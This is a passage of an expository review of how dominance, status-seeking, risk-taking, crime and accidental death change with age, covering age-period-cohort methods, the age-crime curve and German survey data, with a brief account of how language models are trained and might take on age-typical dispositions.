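# How ageing changes dominance-seeking and risk-taking, and what a language model could imitate of it

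## Dominance, status, risk and age: what is being measured

Young adults, especially young men, commit more violence, take more risks and compete more openly for rank than older people do. Criminologists, economists, psychologists and biologists have each studied part of this decline, using different measures and sometimes using one word for several different things. Their work bears on how large the decline is, how much of it remains when researchers follow the same people as they grow older, and what causes it. The decline also raises a question about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from writing by people of every age. A language model does not go through the stages of a human life, so if it acquires human dispositions from that writing, they might be typical of one age, a mixture from several ages, or unrelated to age. The answer matters once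 people let these programs invest money or negotiate for them. The human evidence comes first, because recognising a young man's attitude to risk in a model requires knowing what that attitude looks like in young men.

### Rank, aggression and risk

*Dominance* is rank that a person gains or holds by force, threat or intimidation. *Prestige* is rank that others grant freely, for skill, knowledge or generosity. Henrich and Gil-White drew this distinction in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They argued that humans, who learn a great deal by copying, evolved to pick out the most successful people around them and ingratiate themselves with them to stay close and learn. Most offices contain both kinds. Staff obey a manager because he can sack them, and they take their hardest problems to a colleague with no particular seniority because she is good at solving them.

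One person can have both dominance and prestige. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, give the example of a schoolteacher who controls some pupils through rewards and punishments while others defer to her competence. They treat dominance and prestige as strategies that anyone may use in a given relationship, and they report that people's scores on the two are nearly unrelated (an average correlation of −0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). In their experiment, 191 students in 36 single-sex groups of strangers spent twenty minutes agreeing on which items would be most useful after a crash landing on the moon. Students whom the others feared or admired had more influence on the group's decisions, but only the admired students were well liked.

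It is less clear how separate the two routes are outside such groups. The review *Dominance and Prestige* cites other work that found a positive correlation between them, presumably because both attract people who want high rank. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich add in *Dominance in Humans* that prestige can bring wealth and office, which give people the means to hurt others. This complicates any comparison of ages, because someone who rose by skill at thirty may at sixty hold a post that lets her frighten subordinates, even though her character hasn't changed.

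*Status-seeking* is effort to gain or keep rank by either route. A woman who practises for months to win the local chess championship is seeking status without threatening anyone. This effort is different from rank itself. *Exploring the relationships between dominance behavioral system, mentalization, theory of mind* (Cerciello, Esposito and colleagues, 2024) separates the desire for power, the behaviour that pursues it and the power a person actually has. It summarises an account in which deference from others is one of the signals that switch off competitive behaviour. So if older people compete less, one possible reason is that some have already gained rank and would compete again if someone challenged them.

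Researchers use the word "dominance" in different ways. In *Testosterone and Dominance in Men*, Mazur and Booth (1997) call an act dominant if its apparent intent is to achieve or maintain high status, and they include elections, spelling bees and academic jousting as examples. This is much closer to status-seeking, in the sense just given, than to intimidation. In personality psychology, as Cheng and colleagues note in their comparison of fields, the word usually means a tendency to be assertive, forceful and self-assured. A claim that testosterone is associated with dominance could therefore be about bullying, ambition or a confident manner, depending on who makes it.

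*Aggression* is behaviour intended to harm another person who does not want to be harmed. *Aggression and Violence*, a psychology teaching module from Noba, gives this as the usual definition among researchers. It excludes the pushy salesperson, whom people call aggressive although he has no wish to hurt his customers. Aggression can also occur without any bid for rank. A hired killer, for example, harms his victim for a fee and gains no standing over him. Mazur and Booth put surgery and dentistry in the same category, because their definition requires only an apparent intent to injure, regardless of what the other person wants. The usual definition includes the killing but excludes surgery and dentistry, because the patient agrees to them.

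*Risk-taking* has two meanings. According to *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018), psychologists commonly use it to mean rewarding activities that carry some potential for loss, such as drug use or crime. Economists more often mean a preference for options whose outcomes vary more, whether or not anyone can lose. An economist would call a coin toss for 100 euros or nothing riskier than a certain 50 euros, although neither option can leave anyone poorer. Smoking is risky in the psychologist's sense, even though few smokers have calculated how much its outcomes vary. Neither meaning requires a rival or a victim. A woman who climbs alone and tells no one takes a large risk without seeking rank or harming anybody.

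Researchers also measure risk-taking in three ways, which Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, distinguish:

- Propensity questions ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in some part of life.
- Frequency questions ask how often people do something risky, for instance how many times they had an alcoholic drink in the past seven days.
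- Behavioural measures, or risk tasks, have people choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst.

Bagaïni and colleagues pooled 358 such measures from 579,114 respondents and found low agreement between them. This is partly because people differ in their opportunities to take risks. A man who gave up driving at seventy no longer speeds, even if he would still like to. Of the three kinds of measure, only the tasks normally put everyone in the same situation. It could therefore be true that reckless driving and stated willingness to take risks both fall with age while risk-taking in a lottery task stays the same.

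A decline in dominance-seeking, status-seeking or risk-taking is weak evidence of a decline in the other two. A man might stop fighting at twenty-five but seek promotion until sixty and ride a motorcycle until seventy-five.

### Age, year of birth and year of survey

Suppose a survey in 2004 finds that people of sixty are less willing to take risks than people of twenty. The older group was born in 1944 and the younger in 1984, so the gap might come from age or from growing up at different times. Demographers distinguish three influences, which *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* illustrates with examples from public health. An *age effect* is a change that comes with growing older, like the decline of the heart and blood vessels. A *period effect* comes with calendar time, like a rise in deaths during a famine. A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between people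 born at different times, often because of what they lived through when young. All three plausibly affect risk-taking. In *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2015) cite evidence that people who lived through the Great Depression remained less willing to take financial risks. They also suggest that the financial crisis may have had a period effect, making many households more cautious.

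No survey, however large, can fully separate the three, and the reason is arithmetic. Let each year of age change some score by α, each calendar year by π and each later year of birth by γ:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{age} + \pi \cdot \text{survey year} + \gamma \cdot \text{birth year}$$

Age equals survey year minus birth year, so (age − survey year + birth year) is zero for everyone. Adding any multiple *s* of it to the equation leaves every prediction the same but changes the slopes for age, survey year and birth year from α, π and γ to α + *s*, π − *s* and γ + *s*. Infinitely many combinations of slopes therefore fit the same data equally well, as *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* explains.

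Suppose there are two countries. In the first, willingness to take risks falls by 0.02 points with each year of age, and nothing else affects it. In the second, ageing has no effect, but people born in each year are 0.02 points more willing to take risks than those born the year before, and everyone's willingness falls by 0.02 points each calendar year. Surveys in the two countries would produce identical results every year.

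A *cross-sectional* study compares people of different ages at one time. With the survey year fixed, one more year of age means one earlier year of birth, so the slope is α − γ, ageing mixed with cohort. A *longitudinal* study follows the same people over time. Their birth year stays fixed while age and calendar year advance together, so the slope is α + π, ageing mixed with period. *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research* lists both combinations among the quantities that can be estimated from data, although its labels for the two are the reverse of what the arithmetic implies. If the two designs give the same slope, ageing is the natural explanation. The imaginary second country shows that this isn't proof, but the alternative requires unrelated cohort and period trends that happen to cancel exactly.

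To get further, researchers have to add an outside assumption. Dohmen and colleagues assumed that calendar time affects risk attitudes through the business cycle, so they replaced the survey year with economic growth. This makes the equation solvable because growth goes up and down, while the year rises in a straight line. But if people also grew steadily more cautious over those years for some other reason, the method would count that change as ageing.

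Straight-line trends in cohort or period can tilt an age pattern but cannot put a peak into it, so researchers can separate the curved parts of the age, cohort and period effects without the assumption needed to separate their slopes. A sharp peak, like that of the age-crime curve (the rate of offending or arrest plotted against age), is therefore easier to attribute to age than a gentle, steady decline across adulthood, which cohort and period trends can mimic.

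Longitudinal studies also differ greatly in length. The Dutch survey that Dohmen and colleagues used ran from 1993 to 2011, but the average participant stayed in it for only 3.3 years. An age profile from twenty to eighty therefore combines thousands of short records from different people, none of whom was followed from youth to old age.

Following people over time shows whether they keep their rank relative to one another, which a single survey cannot show. Mata and colleagues found that people's self-reported risk-taking correlates at about 0.5 with their own answers five years later, while their choices between lotteries correlate at only about 0.2. These correlations measure how stable people's ranking is, not whether the whole group takes more or fewer risks than before. The boldest people at twenty can still be the boldest of their generation at sixty after everyone in it has become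 more cautious, just as the tallest children in a school class mostly stay the tallest while the whole class grows.

### The size of a difference

Studies of ageing use different scales. The Dutch participants rated six statements about investments from 1 to 7, while people in the German survey that Dohmen and colleagues used for comparison rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. To compare the two, the researchers converted both into *standard deviations*. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, or roughly how far a typical person is from the mean. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

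If young people's average score is half a standard deviation above old people's, the average young person scores higher than about 69% of old people, and a randomly chosen young person outscores a randomly chosen old person about 64% of the time. If the gap is 0.2 standard deviations, the figures are 58% and 56%. With gaps of that size, age is a weak predictor of any one person's score, even though the difference can matter a good deal across a population.

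Expressing age differences in standard deviations makes them look smaller when a measure is noisy, which matters for risk tasks. Random error spreads the scores out and so enlarges the standard deviation. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the share of the variation between people that is not random error at 0.61 for propensity questions and 0.25 for behavioural measures. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the square root of that share. If ageing lowered the underlying disposition by half a standard deviation in both cases, a typical propensity question would show a fall of about 0.39 and a typical task a fall of 0.25. Laboratory tasks should therefore show a smaller age difference than questions even if ageing changed the dispositions behind people's answers and choices equally.

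### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that convert a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of one). In *pretraining*, the first stage, a computer goes through an enormous amount of text, such as web pages, books, forum threads and news reports, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the piece that came next a little more probable. Most of this text isn't labelled with the writer's age, but a teenager's forum post and a pensioner's letter to a newspaper tend to continue in different ways, and numbers that reflect the difference yield better predictions. The result is a *base model*. Given the opening of almost any document, it produces a continuation that fits the opening's style and content, whoever the writer appears to be.

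*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant with a consistent manner. Developers typically train it further on example conversations, then have people or other models score its answers, and adjust the model's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model's *persona* is the character whose words it is producing at a given moment. After post-training, the default persona is a helpful assistant, usually of no stated age, but a user can assign another by asking the model to answer as a nineteen-year-old recruit or a retired judge. A researcher who gives a model a questionnaire about risk is testing the combined effects of the pretraining text, the post-training and the persona, and can begin to separate them only by changing one while holding the others fixed.

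## Crime, killing and fatal accidents by age

Records of arrests, convictions and deaths are the oldest evidence on how behaviour changes with age. They cover whole countries and show what people did, whereas questionnaires depend on what people say about themselves. But they cover only extreme events. Most people never rob anyone or die in a crash, so a fall in these rates shows a change in a small minority, and researchers have to infer from it how everyone else changes.

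### From Quetelet to a universal curve

In 1831 the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet published a study of the "propensity for crime" at different ages. He compared the number of people of each age accused before the French courts in the late 1820s with the number of people of that age in the population, so that an age group would not seem more criminal just because it was larger. The rate rose steeply through adolescence, peaked at around twenty-five and fell for the rest of life. Quetelet thought age affected crime more strongly than anything else he had examined.

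Later researchers kept finding similar curves, and in 1983 the American criminologists Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson proposed the pattern as a general law. They claimed that offending always and everywhere peaks sharply in adolescence and then declines, as summarised in *Age and Its Relation to Crime in Taiwan and the United States* (Steffensmeier, Zhong and Lu, 2017). Hirschi and Gottfredson called this a brute fact of criminology and gave examples going back to England and Wales in the 1840s.

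If the curve has the same shape among rich and poor, in farming villages and in industrial cities, then wealth and city life can't be what produces it. Ageing itself could explain the curve, but so could a social cause that exists in every society, such as parents supervising children less as they grow up.

It was also unclear what "the same shape" meant. It could mean that crime peaks at the same age and falls equally fast in every society, or more loosely that every society has a rise, a single peak and a long decline, though the timing can differ. American arrests for serious offences between 1952 and 1987 fit the looser meaning, because the details of the curve changed while its general mathematical form persisted. The encyclopedia article *Age and Crime* likewise describes the relationship as remarkably similar across periods, places and types of crime, but calls "invariance" an overstatement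 because the peak age, the median age and the speed of the decline all vary.

### How many people offend, and how often

A rate of offending is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{offences per 1,000 people} = \text{offenders per 1,000 people} \times \text{offences per offender}$$

The age-crime curve can fall because some people stop offending or because offenders commit fewer crimes each. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 twenty-year-olds commit five offences each in a year, and by thirty-five the group's yearly total has dropped from 500 to 250. Half of the offenders may have stopped while the other 50 carry on as before, or all 100 may still offend, but half as often. The curve is the same in both cases, but in the first, ageing has had no effect on the people who are still offending.

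Throughout the 1980s, criminologists argued about why crime declines with age. Alfred Blumstein and Jacqueline Cohen held that it declined mostly because people stopped offending, and that men who stayed active offended about as often as they had when young. Hirschi and Gottfredson thought that active offenders slowed down too. The answer matters for prison sentences, because locking up a thirty-five-year-old burglar prevents far more burglaries if he still offends as often as he did at twenty.

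The psychologist Terrie Moffitt (1993) proposed in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior* that the curve combines a small *life-course-persistent* group, antisocial at every stage of life, and a larger *adolescence-limited* group, antisocial only as teenagers. This would explain why the worst-behaved children tend to become the worst-behaved adults, even though the share of people who behave antisocially rises almost tenfold during adolescence and then drops again. For example, if 5 boys in 100 belong to the persistent group and another 45 join them for a few years, the share rises from 5% to 50% and falls back, while the original five remain the worst-behaved throughout.

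Moffitt gave the groups different causes. In the persistent group, she argued, neuropsychological problems in early childhood lead to trouble at home and school that builds up over the years. The others are physically mature teenagers who still lack the independence of adults, and they copy delinquent classmates who seem to have it. Once they have jobs and homes of their own, they have much less reason to keep offending. A court may be unable to tell a seventeen-year-old boy in one group from one in the other, because their current offences can be the same.

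If Moffitt is right, crime declines after the peak mostly because ordinary teenagers stop offending, and the small persistent group should decline much less. Robert Sampson and John Laub looked for such a group among 500 Massachusetts boys whom the courts had sent to reform schools around 1940. They traced criminal and death records and interviewed some of the survivors to cover the boys' lives from age 7 to 70. If lifelong offenders are common anywhere, they should be common in this sample. In *Life-Course Desisters?* (2003), Sampson and Laub report finding no group whose rate of crime stayed stable with age. Crime declined sooner or later in every group, whether they grouped the men by childhood risk factors or by their whole pattern of offending. Childhood characteristics and family background also did not predict the long-term course of a man's offending.

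Critics questioned how the study handled groups. The usual statistical method sorts life histories into a handful of typical curves, even if people differ only by degree. Daniel Nagin and Richard Tremblay published a comment on whether such groups are fact or fiction, and Sampson and Laub (2005) wrote a combative reply. The decline appeared however Sampson and Laub divided the men, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved.

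This is some of the best evidence that ageing lowers offending, even among people who offended a lot when young. The decline is unlikely to be a period effect, because crime in the United States rose steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, when these men were between their thirties and their fifties. The sample's main weakness is that it includes only delinquent white boys from one city and one generation.

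### Later peaks outside the United States

Nearly all the evidence for a universal curve came from the United States and a few similar countries. Taiwan is a useful test because its police collect arrest data centrally, with standard definitions of offences and nearly complete coverage. Steffensmeier and colleagues compared Taiwanese and American arrests for a range of offences and found that Taiwan's age patterns differed clearly from the American ones and from the pattern Hirschi and Gottfredson had projected.

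Steffensmeier, Lu and Schwartz (2021) later compared the sexes separately in *Gender Variation in the Age-Crime Relation in Cross-National Context*. Men and women had strikingly similar curves within both Taiwan and the United States, but both Taiwanese curves were less peaked and shifted towards older ages. The similarity concerns only shape, since women could offend much less than men at every age and still have a curve of the same shape. Country therefore predicted the timing of offending better than sex did, and the researchers concluded that any biological processes behind the curve must be considerably mutable. The result is hard to explain by male hormones alone, which would lead one to expect a larger difference between men and women than between the countries.

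South Korea also differs from the United States. According to the magazine Research Outreach, Steffensmeier, Lu and Na plotted the ages of homicide offenders there and again found a significant departure from the adolescent spike. Homicide is useful for comparing countries because nearly all police forces act on a killing, whereas a fifteen-year-old caught shoplifting may be arrested in one country and only warned in another.

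*International and Historical Variation in the Age-Crime Curve* (*Annual Review of Criminology*, 2025) reviews historical and cross-national evidence. Outside the United States, crime most often peaked after adolescence and was spread over a wider range of ages. Teenagers' share of offending was typically far below the majority that the standard account projects, and adult crime was often sizable and serious. The review attributes the differences to what each society expects of people at a given age, how closely it supervises them and what opportunities they have for crime.

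Opportunity can also change how crime varies with age within the United States. When researchers interviewed 394 adults in Oklahoma City in 1991, tax cheating did not follow the usual age pattern. Seventeen-year-olds have little opportunity to cheat on taxes because few owe enough to make it worthwhile.

These comparisons weaken the strict reading of invariance much more than the loose one, because offending still falls after the later peak. They are also mostly cross-sectional, which matters a good deal in countries that changed as quickly as Taiwan and South Korea. A Taiwanese man of fifty and his son grew up in very different economies, so a cohort effect could alter the curve for any single year even if both men's offending followed the American pattern as they aged.

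### The American peak moves

In the United States, overall arrests no longer peak in adolescence. According to Tuttle's *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* (2024), the overall arrest rate for American males used to peak at around 18, but in 2019 it peaked at 27. Tuttle attributes the shift to a sudden fall in the proportion of offences committed by males aged 15 to 19. By 2024 the peak age of arrest had reached 32, according to FBI data reported in *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* (2025).

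The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) reconstructs US arrest rates from 1980 to 2024. The juvenile rate peaked in 1996 at 16,700 arrests per 100,000 people aged 10 to 17, which is higher than the adult rate in any year of the series. By 2024 the juvenile rate had fallen 83% to 2,891, little more than half the adult rate of 5,301.

The Public Policy Institute of California found that the state's violent felony arrest rate for people aged 18 to 22 also fell, from 1,712 per 100,000 in 1994 to 840 in 2019, while the rate for people in their late thirties and older rose. *Rethinking one of criminology's 'brute facts'* (Matthews and Minton, 2018) found that convictions of young people in Scotland fell between 1989 and 2011, mainly because courts convicted fewer young men.

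It would be easy to conclude that Americans now become more criminal as they approach thirty. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Let each person's rate of offending halve between the ages of 20 and 35, and let the younger generation start from a much lower level:

| | Offences per 1,000 at age 20 | Offences per 1,000 at age 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Older generation | 100 (fifteen years ago) | 50 (now) |
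| Younger generation | 40 (now) | 20 (in fifteen years) |

The older generation's offending rate has halved, and the younger generation's is about to. Taken alone, this year's figures show an apparent rise of a quarter, from 40 offences at age 20 to 50 at age 35. The rise appears only because the figures compare two generations, and the older one offended more at every age.

The same process can move a peak. A steady trend from one generation to the next tilts the age pattern, and tilting a curve shifts its highest point. Let the logarithm of the offending rate *r* follow a parabola that is highest at age *p*, and let each birth year offend less than the one before by a constant proportion *g*. In a single year's data, older people then have an extra advantage of *g* for each year of age:

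$$\ln r(a) = c - k(a-p)^2 + g\,a, \qquad \text{so the peak is at } a = p + \frac{g}{2k}$$

Here *c* sets the overall level and *k* sets how sharply the curve bends. In the table, offending at age 20 fell from 100 to 40 over fifteen birth years, or about 6% a year. If the true curve peaks at 18 and halves by 33, a trend of that size moves the apparent peak to about 28. If the curve instead falls to a quarter of its peak by 33, the apparent peak moves only to about 23. Real age-crime curves aren't parabolas, since they rise faster than they fall, but the example shows that the apparent peak can be in the late twenties even when people offend most at 18.

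The arrest data suggest that something like this has happened. *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* still finds the familiar curve when the data are arranged by year of birth. The study of the 2024 arrests likewise finds that, for most offences, desistance (the process by which people stop offending) still appears after the teenage years within recent cohorts. It attributes the older peaks for burglary and larceny-theft to differences in how prone each cohort is to offend overall. The evidence for a cohort explanation is more ambiguous for aggravated assault, which matters here because assault is more closely related to dominance than shoplifting is. The peak ages for murder, robbery, rape and motor vehicle theft have stayed near their historical norms.

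*Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves?* (2025) covers 1980 to 2019, almost the same years as Tuttle's study, but still places the peak age in the late teens rather than at 27. The results probably differ because Tuttle pools all arrests of males, whereas the 2025 analysis compares curves for multiple offences. A pooled peak depends heavily on the most common offences, and the Council on Criminal Justice notes that the largest category is a mix of simple assault, vandalism, fraud and public-order offences. Both studies find that the age-crime curve changed because arrests fell steeply among teenagers. The 2025 analysis also finds that arrest rates in midlife have risen, and that people in their early twenties now offend less than people of that age used to.

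Moffitt's theory may explain this pattern. If fewer teenagers now pass through a delinquent phase, perhaps because they spend less time together unsupervised, the adolescence-limited group shrinks while the persistent group remains. Arrests would then be spread more evenly across ages, and the average age at arrest would be higher, even if nobody in the persistent group had changed. Arrest totals can't confirm this because they don't separate the number of offenders from how often each one offends.

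### Killing

Police are less likely to overlook homicide than any other offence, and much of it resembles violent dominance-seeking. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson studied killings in which the killer and victim were unrelated and of the same sex, because such people are the most likely to be rivals. In both Chicago and England and Wales, men in their twenties had the highest rates of killing, and women killed other women far less often at any age. Chicago's rates were roughly thirty times as high as those of England and Wales, but they varied with age in nearly the same way. Whatever made Chicago so dangerous had therefore raised the risk by about the same factor at every age.

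More recent figures cover many more countries in less detail. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Youth Factsheet*, which draws on its 2023 study, reports that about 44% of homicide suspects in 68 countries were aged 15 to 29. That age group was heavily over-represented, since it made up 23% of the population in the Americas and 16% in Europe. Suspects were older in Europe than in the Americas, partly because Europeans are older and perhaps also because gangs commit a large share of the killings in the Americas.

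Homicide victims resemble offenders in some respects. Men and boys made up 81% of victims worldwide in 2021. Boys and girls under ten have about the same risk of being killed, but after that age males have a higher risk. In the Americas, men aged 15 to 29 had the highest risk, at 53.6 deaths per 100,000 a year. UNODC considers its data on victims' ages in Asia, Africa and Oceania too limited for reliable regional estimates. These age patterns therefore come from two regions, which together hold well under a third of the world's population.

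The ages of homicide victims vary from place to place. In a rural district of South Africa between 2000 and 2007, men's risk of being killed peaked in their thirties, at 289.5 deaths per 100,000 a year, according to *Injury mortality in rural South Africa 2000–2007*. Women's risk was highest in their seventies, at 96.8, although that estimate rests on few deaths and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 186. *Suicide Mortality in Comparison to Traffic Accidents and Homicides* shows that in Germany in 2010 the rate for men stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per 100,000 from the late teens to the late forties. These figures don't contradict a youthful peak among killers, because they count victims, whose ages can differ from those of their killers.

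### Fatal accidents and the gap between the sexes

In Germany, traffic death rates peaked in the late teens and early twenties, unlike homicide victimisation rates. The male traffic death rate rose from 1.1 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 14 to 14.3 at ages 20 to 24, then fell to 5.4 by the early forties. The female rate peaked earlier, at 5.5 in the late teens, and fell to 1.4 by the early forties.

In *Sexual Selection and the Male:Female Mortality Ratio* (2004), Daniel Kruger and Randolph Nesse measured male risk by dividing the male death rate by the female rate at each age. They did this for 11 leading causes of death in the United States and for overall mortality in 20 countries. The ratio was highest in early adulthood, when accidents and violence account for many of the deaths. They attributed the peak to sexual selection, arguing that competition for mates favoured riskier strategies in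 males.

A ratio needs careful handling, because it depends as much on women's deaths as on men's. The German traffic figures make this plain:

| Age | Men's traffic deaths per 100,000 | Women's | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 20–24 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 30–34 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 40–44 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The number of extra male deaths is greatest in the early twenties, but the ratio of male to female deaths is higher at forty, because women's deaths fall even faster than men's between those ages. *Changing mobility patterns and road mortality among pre-license teens* reports that the ratio on Dutch roads stays at about three from the age of 15 onwards, so it is already that high before boys are old enough to drive a car. In the same data, the gap in all unnatural deaths is widest at around 20 to 24.

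The ratio of male to female deaths from all causes also depends on how many people die of disease. Suppose accidents and violence kill 90 young men and 30 young women per 100,000 in a year, and disease kills another 30 of each. The ratio is 120 to 60, or 2. If disease killed 300 of each, as it might have before modern medicine, the ratio would be 390 to 330, or about 1.2, even if young men behaved the same way. Nesse and Kruger give this as the reason the gap between the sexes was much smaller a century ago. The ratio is high today partly because antibiotics and clean water have reduced deaths from disease.

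*Unnatural-cause mortality patterns of Northern Finnish men and women diverge in adolescence* followed one group of 12,143 people for a median of 52 years, which avoids comparing different generations. In that group, 229 men and 59 women died of unnatural causes. Women's risk of such a death was 73% lower than men's, while their risk of a natural death was only 25% lower. However, unnatural deaths normally include suicides, and in Germany the suicide rate among men rose with age, from 13.1 per 100,000 in the early twenties to 24.8 in the early fifties. Counting suicides together with crashes and killings therefore hides part of the decline in crashes and killings with age.

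In Sweden, the bulge in young men's mortality that demographers call the *accident hump* has also shifted towards younger ages over the long run. *A Secular Trend toward Earlier Male Sexual Maturity* interprets this as a sign that boys have been maturing earlier, but notes that the timing also depends on when a society lets young men hunt or drive. American arrests have recently shifted towards older ages. The two trends come from different countries and periods, but they make it unlikely that physical maturation alone determines when young men get into trouble.

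### What the records leave out about motive

An arrest record lists the offence, the date and the suspect's age, but reveals little about his motive. A nineteen-year-old who robs another man in the street may want money (material gain), his friends' admiration (status) or the other man's fear (dominance). Arrest statistics count all three cases as robbery. If robbery declines with age, any of these motives could have weakened, or the men could have found better-paid work.

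Researchers have to read case files to learn about motives. Wilson and Daly did this for killings in Detroit in 1972 and found that many of those between men began as quarrels over an insult or a loss of face. This supports the idea that rivalry over rank causes much of this violence. But case files record what witnesses and detectives thought, and the survivor of a fight has a strong reason to describe it as self-defence.

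The records can also miss older people's part in violence. UNODC observes that the leaders of criminal organisations may be older, while the rank and file are typically young men. If a boss of fifty-five orders a killing to protect his rank and a man of twenty carries it out, the police are more likely to record the younger man as a suspect. The older man's use of force to stay dominant may then be counted only as a young man's crime. Group crimes also skew arrest totals towards the young, because three teenagers who rob someone together can produce three arrests, while a man of forty who robs someone alone produces one.

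Arrest figures are also hard to interpret because they depend on enforcement as well as offending. The Council on Criminal Justice attributes the long decline in American arrests partly to shifts in enforcement, and drug arrests roughly halved between 2019 and 2024. If police become less willing to arrest teenagers for minor offences, the age curve for those offences flattens even if teenagers behave as before.

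Motive is even harder to establish for fatal accidents, because the person who could explain what happened is often dead. A young man who crashes at night might have been showing off to his passengers, or he might have been tired, drunk or new to driving. Drivers gain experience with age, so deaths per 100,000 people would fall after the early twenties even if drivers never became more cautious. The rate also depends on how much people drive, which varies by sex and age. Even the manner of death is sometimes undetermined. In the Finnish study, nobody could establish whether 31 of the 874 deaths were natural.

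## What people of different ages say about taking risks

Survey interviewers can ask students, plumbers and pensioners the same question about risk, whereas arrest and death records cover only people who break the law or die. Some interviewers return to the same people for years, which helps to show whether individuals grow more cautious as they age or whether the older generations were always more cautious.

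### The question and the people who answer it

The best-known question about risk-taking comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984. Respondents rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). In some years they also rate their willingness to take risks in driving, money, leisure, work, health and dealings with other people. When grown children move out of their parents' home, their new households join the survey, so it doesn't automatically lose people as they become independent.

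Josef, Richter and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Life Span*, used answers from 44,076 members of this panel aged 18 to 85. Interviewers asked the general question in nine of the years from 2004 to 2014. They asked about the six areas in 2004, 2009 and 2014, and 11,903 people answered at least twice.

### How large the decline is

At the start of the period, people's general willingness to take risks was on average 0.17 points lower for every ten years of age. The difference was largest between ages 20 and 30. Schurer (2015), in *Lifecycle Patterns in the Socioeconomic Gradient of Risk Preferences*, gives the standard deviation of answers to this question as 2.3 points, so 0.17 points is about 0.07 standard deviations. At that rate, 70-year-olds average nearly 0.4 standard deviations below 20-year-olds.

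That comparison is cross-sectional, so it mixes the effects of ageing with differences between cohorts. Josef and colleagues conclude that the longitudinal results roughly agree with it. Their estimates support this for young adults. On their fitted curve, the score of a man who was 20 at the start fell by about 0.4 points over the next ten years. The agreement is much weaker in midlife. Around the early forties, the cross-sectional comparison implies a fall of 0.13 points in ten years, but the estimated change for men of that age was 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

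Dohmen and colleagues used the same question in the same panel, with data up to 2011, and arrived at a much steeper decline of about 0.22 standard deviations per decade. They started from a simple comparison of ages, which gave 0.012 standard deviations per year. Once they allowed for year of birth, the figure rose to 0.022, because people born later appeared to be less willing to take risks at any given age, by 0.010 for each birth year. The cross-sectional slope is the age slope minus the cohort slope:

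$$\alpha - \gamma = -0.022 - (-0.010) = -0.012$$

On this reading, older Germans have grown more cautious but belong to bolder generations, and the second fact hides almost half of the first.

The data can be explained equally well by assuming that generations don't differ, that ageing lowers willingness to take risks by 0.012 a year, and that everyone's willingness also fell by 0.010 each calendar year. Dohmen and colleagues excluded this explanation by using economic growth in place of the survey year. Willingness was 0.039 standard deviations higher for each extra percentage point of growth, but growth could not account for a steady yearly decline, so their method attributed that decline to differences between generations. Their larger estimate of the effect of ageing depends on this substitution.

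The economy seems to affect people's answers. In Schurer's tabulation of the panel, the share of respondents who chose 0 rose from 4.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2009, when the German economy shrank by about 5%, and fell to 5.9% a year later. Ageing is too slow to explain these changes. However, 8.2% also chose 0 in 2004, when Germany was not in recession, so economic growth is not the only thing that affects the answers from year to year.

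The longer run of data gives another reason to doubt that ageing lowers willingness to take risks by 0.22 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, the willingness of men in their early forties should have dropped by about half a point between 2004 and 2014, but it hardly changed. Either something else raised everyone's willingness by nearly as much during that decade, or the estimate is too high for midlife.

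Dohmen and colleagues still found a decline when they replaced growth with unemployment or stock-market returns, and when they compared people only with their own earlier answers. The decline was smaller in their Dutch data with that last check, and smaller in the German data with two other statistical techniques. The direction of the age difference is therefore much better established than its size. Estimates from this one German question range from about 0.07 to 0.22 standard deviations per decade, and some longitudinal changes in midlife are even smaller.

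Individuals vary far more than these averages suggest. Josef and colleagues estimated that people's ten-year changes had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The average change in midlife was near zero, so almost as many people must have become bolder as became more cautious. People who became more outgoing or more open to new experiences also tended to become more willing to take risks, but changes in willingness were unrelated to changes in income. People's rank relative to others was less stable in early adulthood and old age than in middle age. Answers given five or ten years apart correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 among people aged 18 to 30, 0.4 to 0.6 in middle age and 0.25 to 0.3 after 70.

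### Driving, money and other areas

Answers to the general question can obscure differences between areas of life. The table gives Josef and colleagues' estimates in points on the 0-to-10 scale. The first two columns of figures are for people in their early forties.

| Area | Difference per ten years of age | Men's change over ten years | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.81 |
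| Driving | −0.41 | +0.21 | −1.21 |
| Money | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.97 |
| Leisure | −0.36 | −0.16 | −1.02 |
| Work | −0.34 | −0.48 | −0.83 |
| Health | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.85 |
| Dealings with others | −0.16 | +0.03 | −0.26 |

Driving is the oddest case. Older people reported less willingness to take risks on the road than younger people did, yet the same people reported more willingness as the years passed. Josef and colleagues suggest, while calling it speculative, that drivers grow more confident in their skill. This can't be the whole explanation. Subtracting the cross-sectional slope from the longitudinal one removes ageing altogether:

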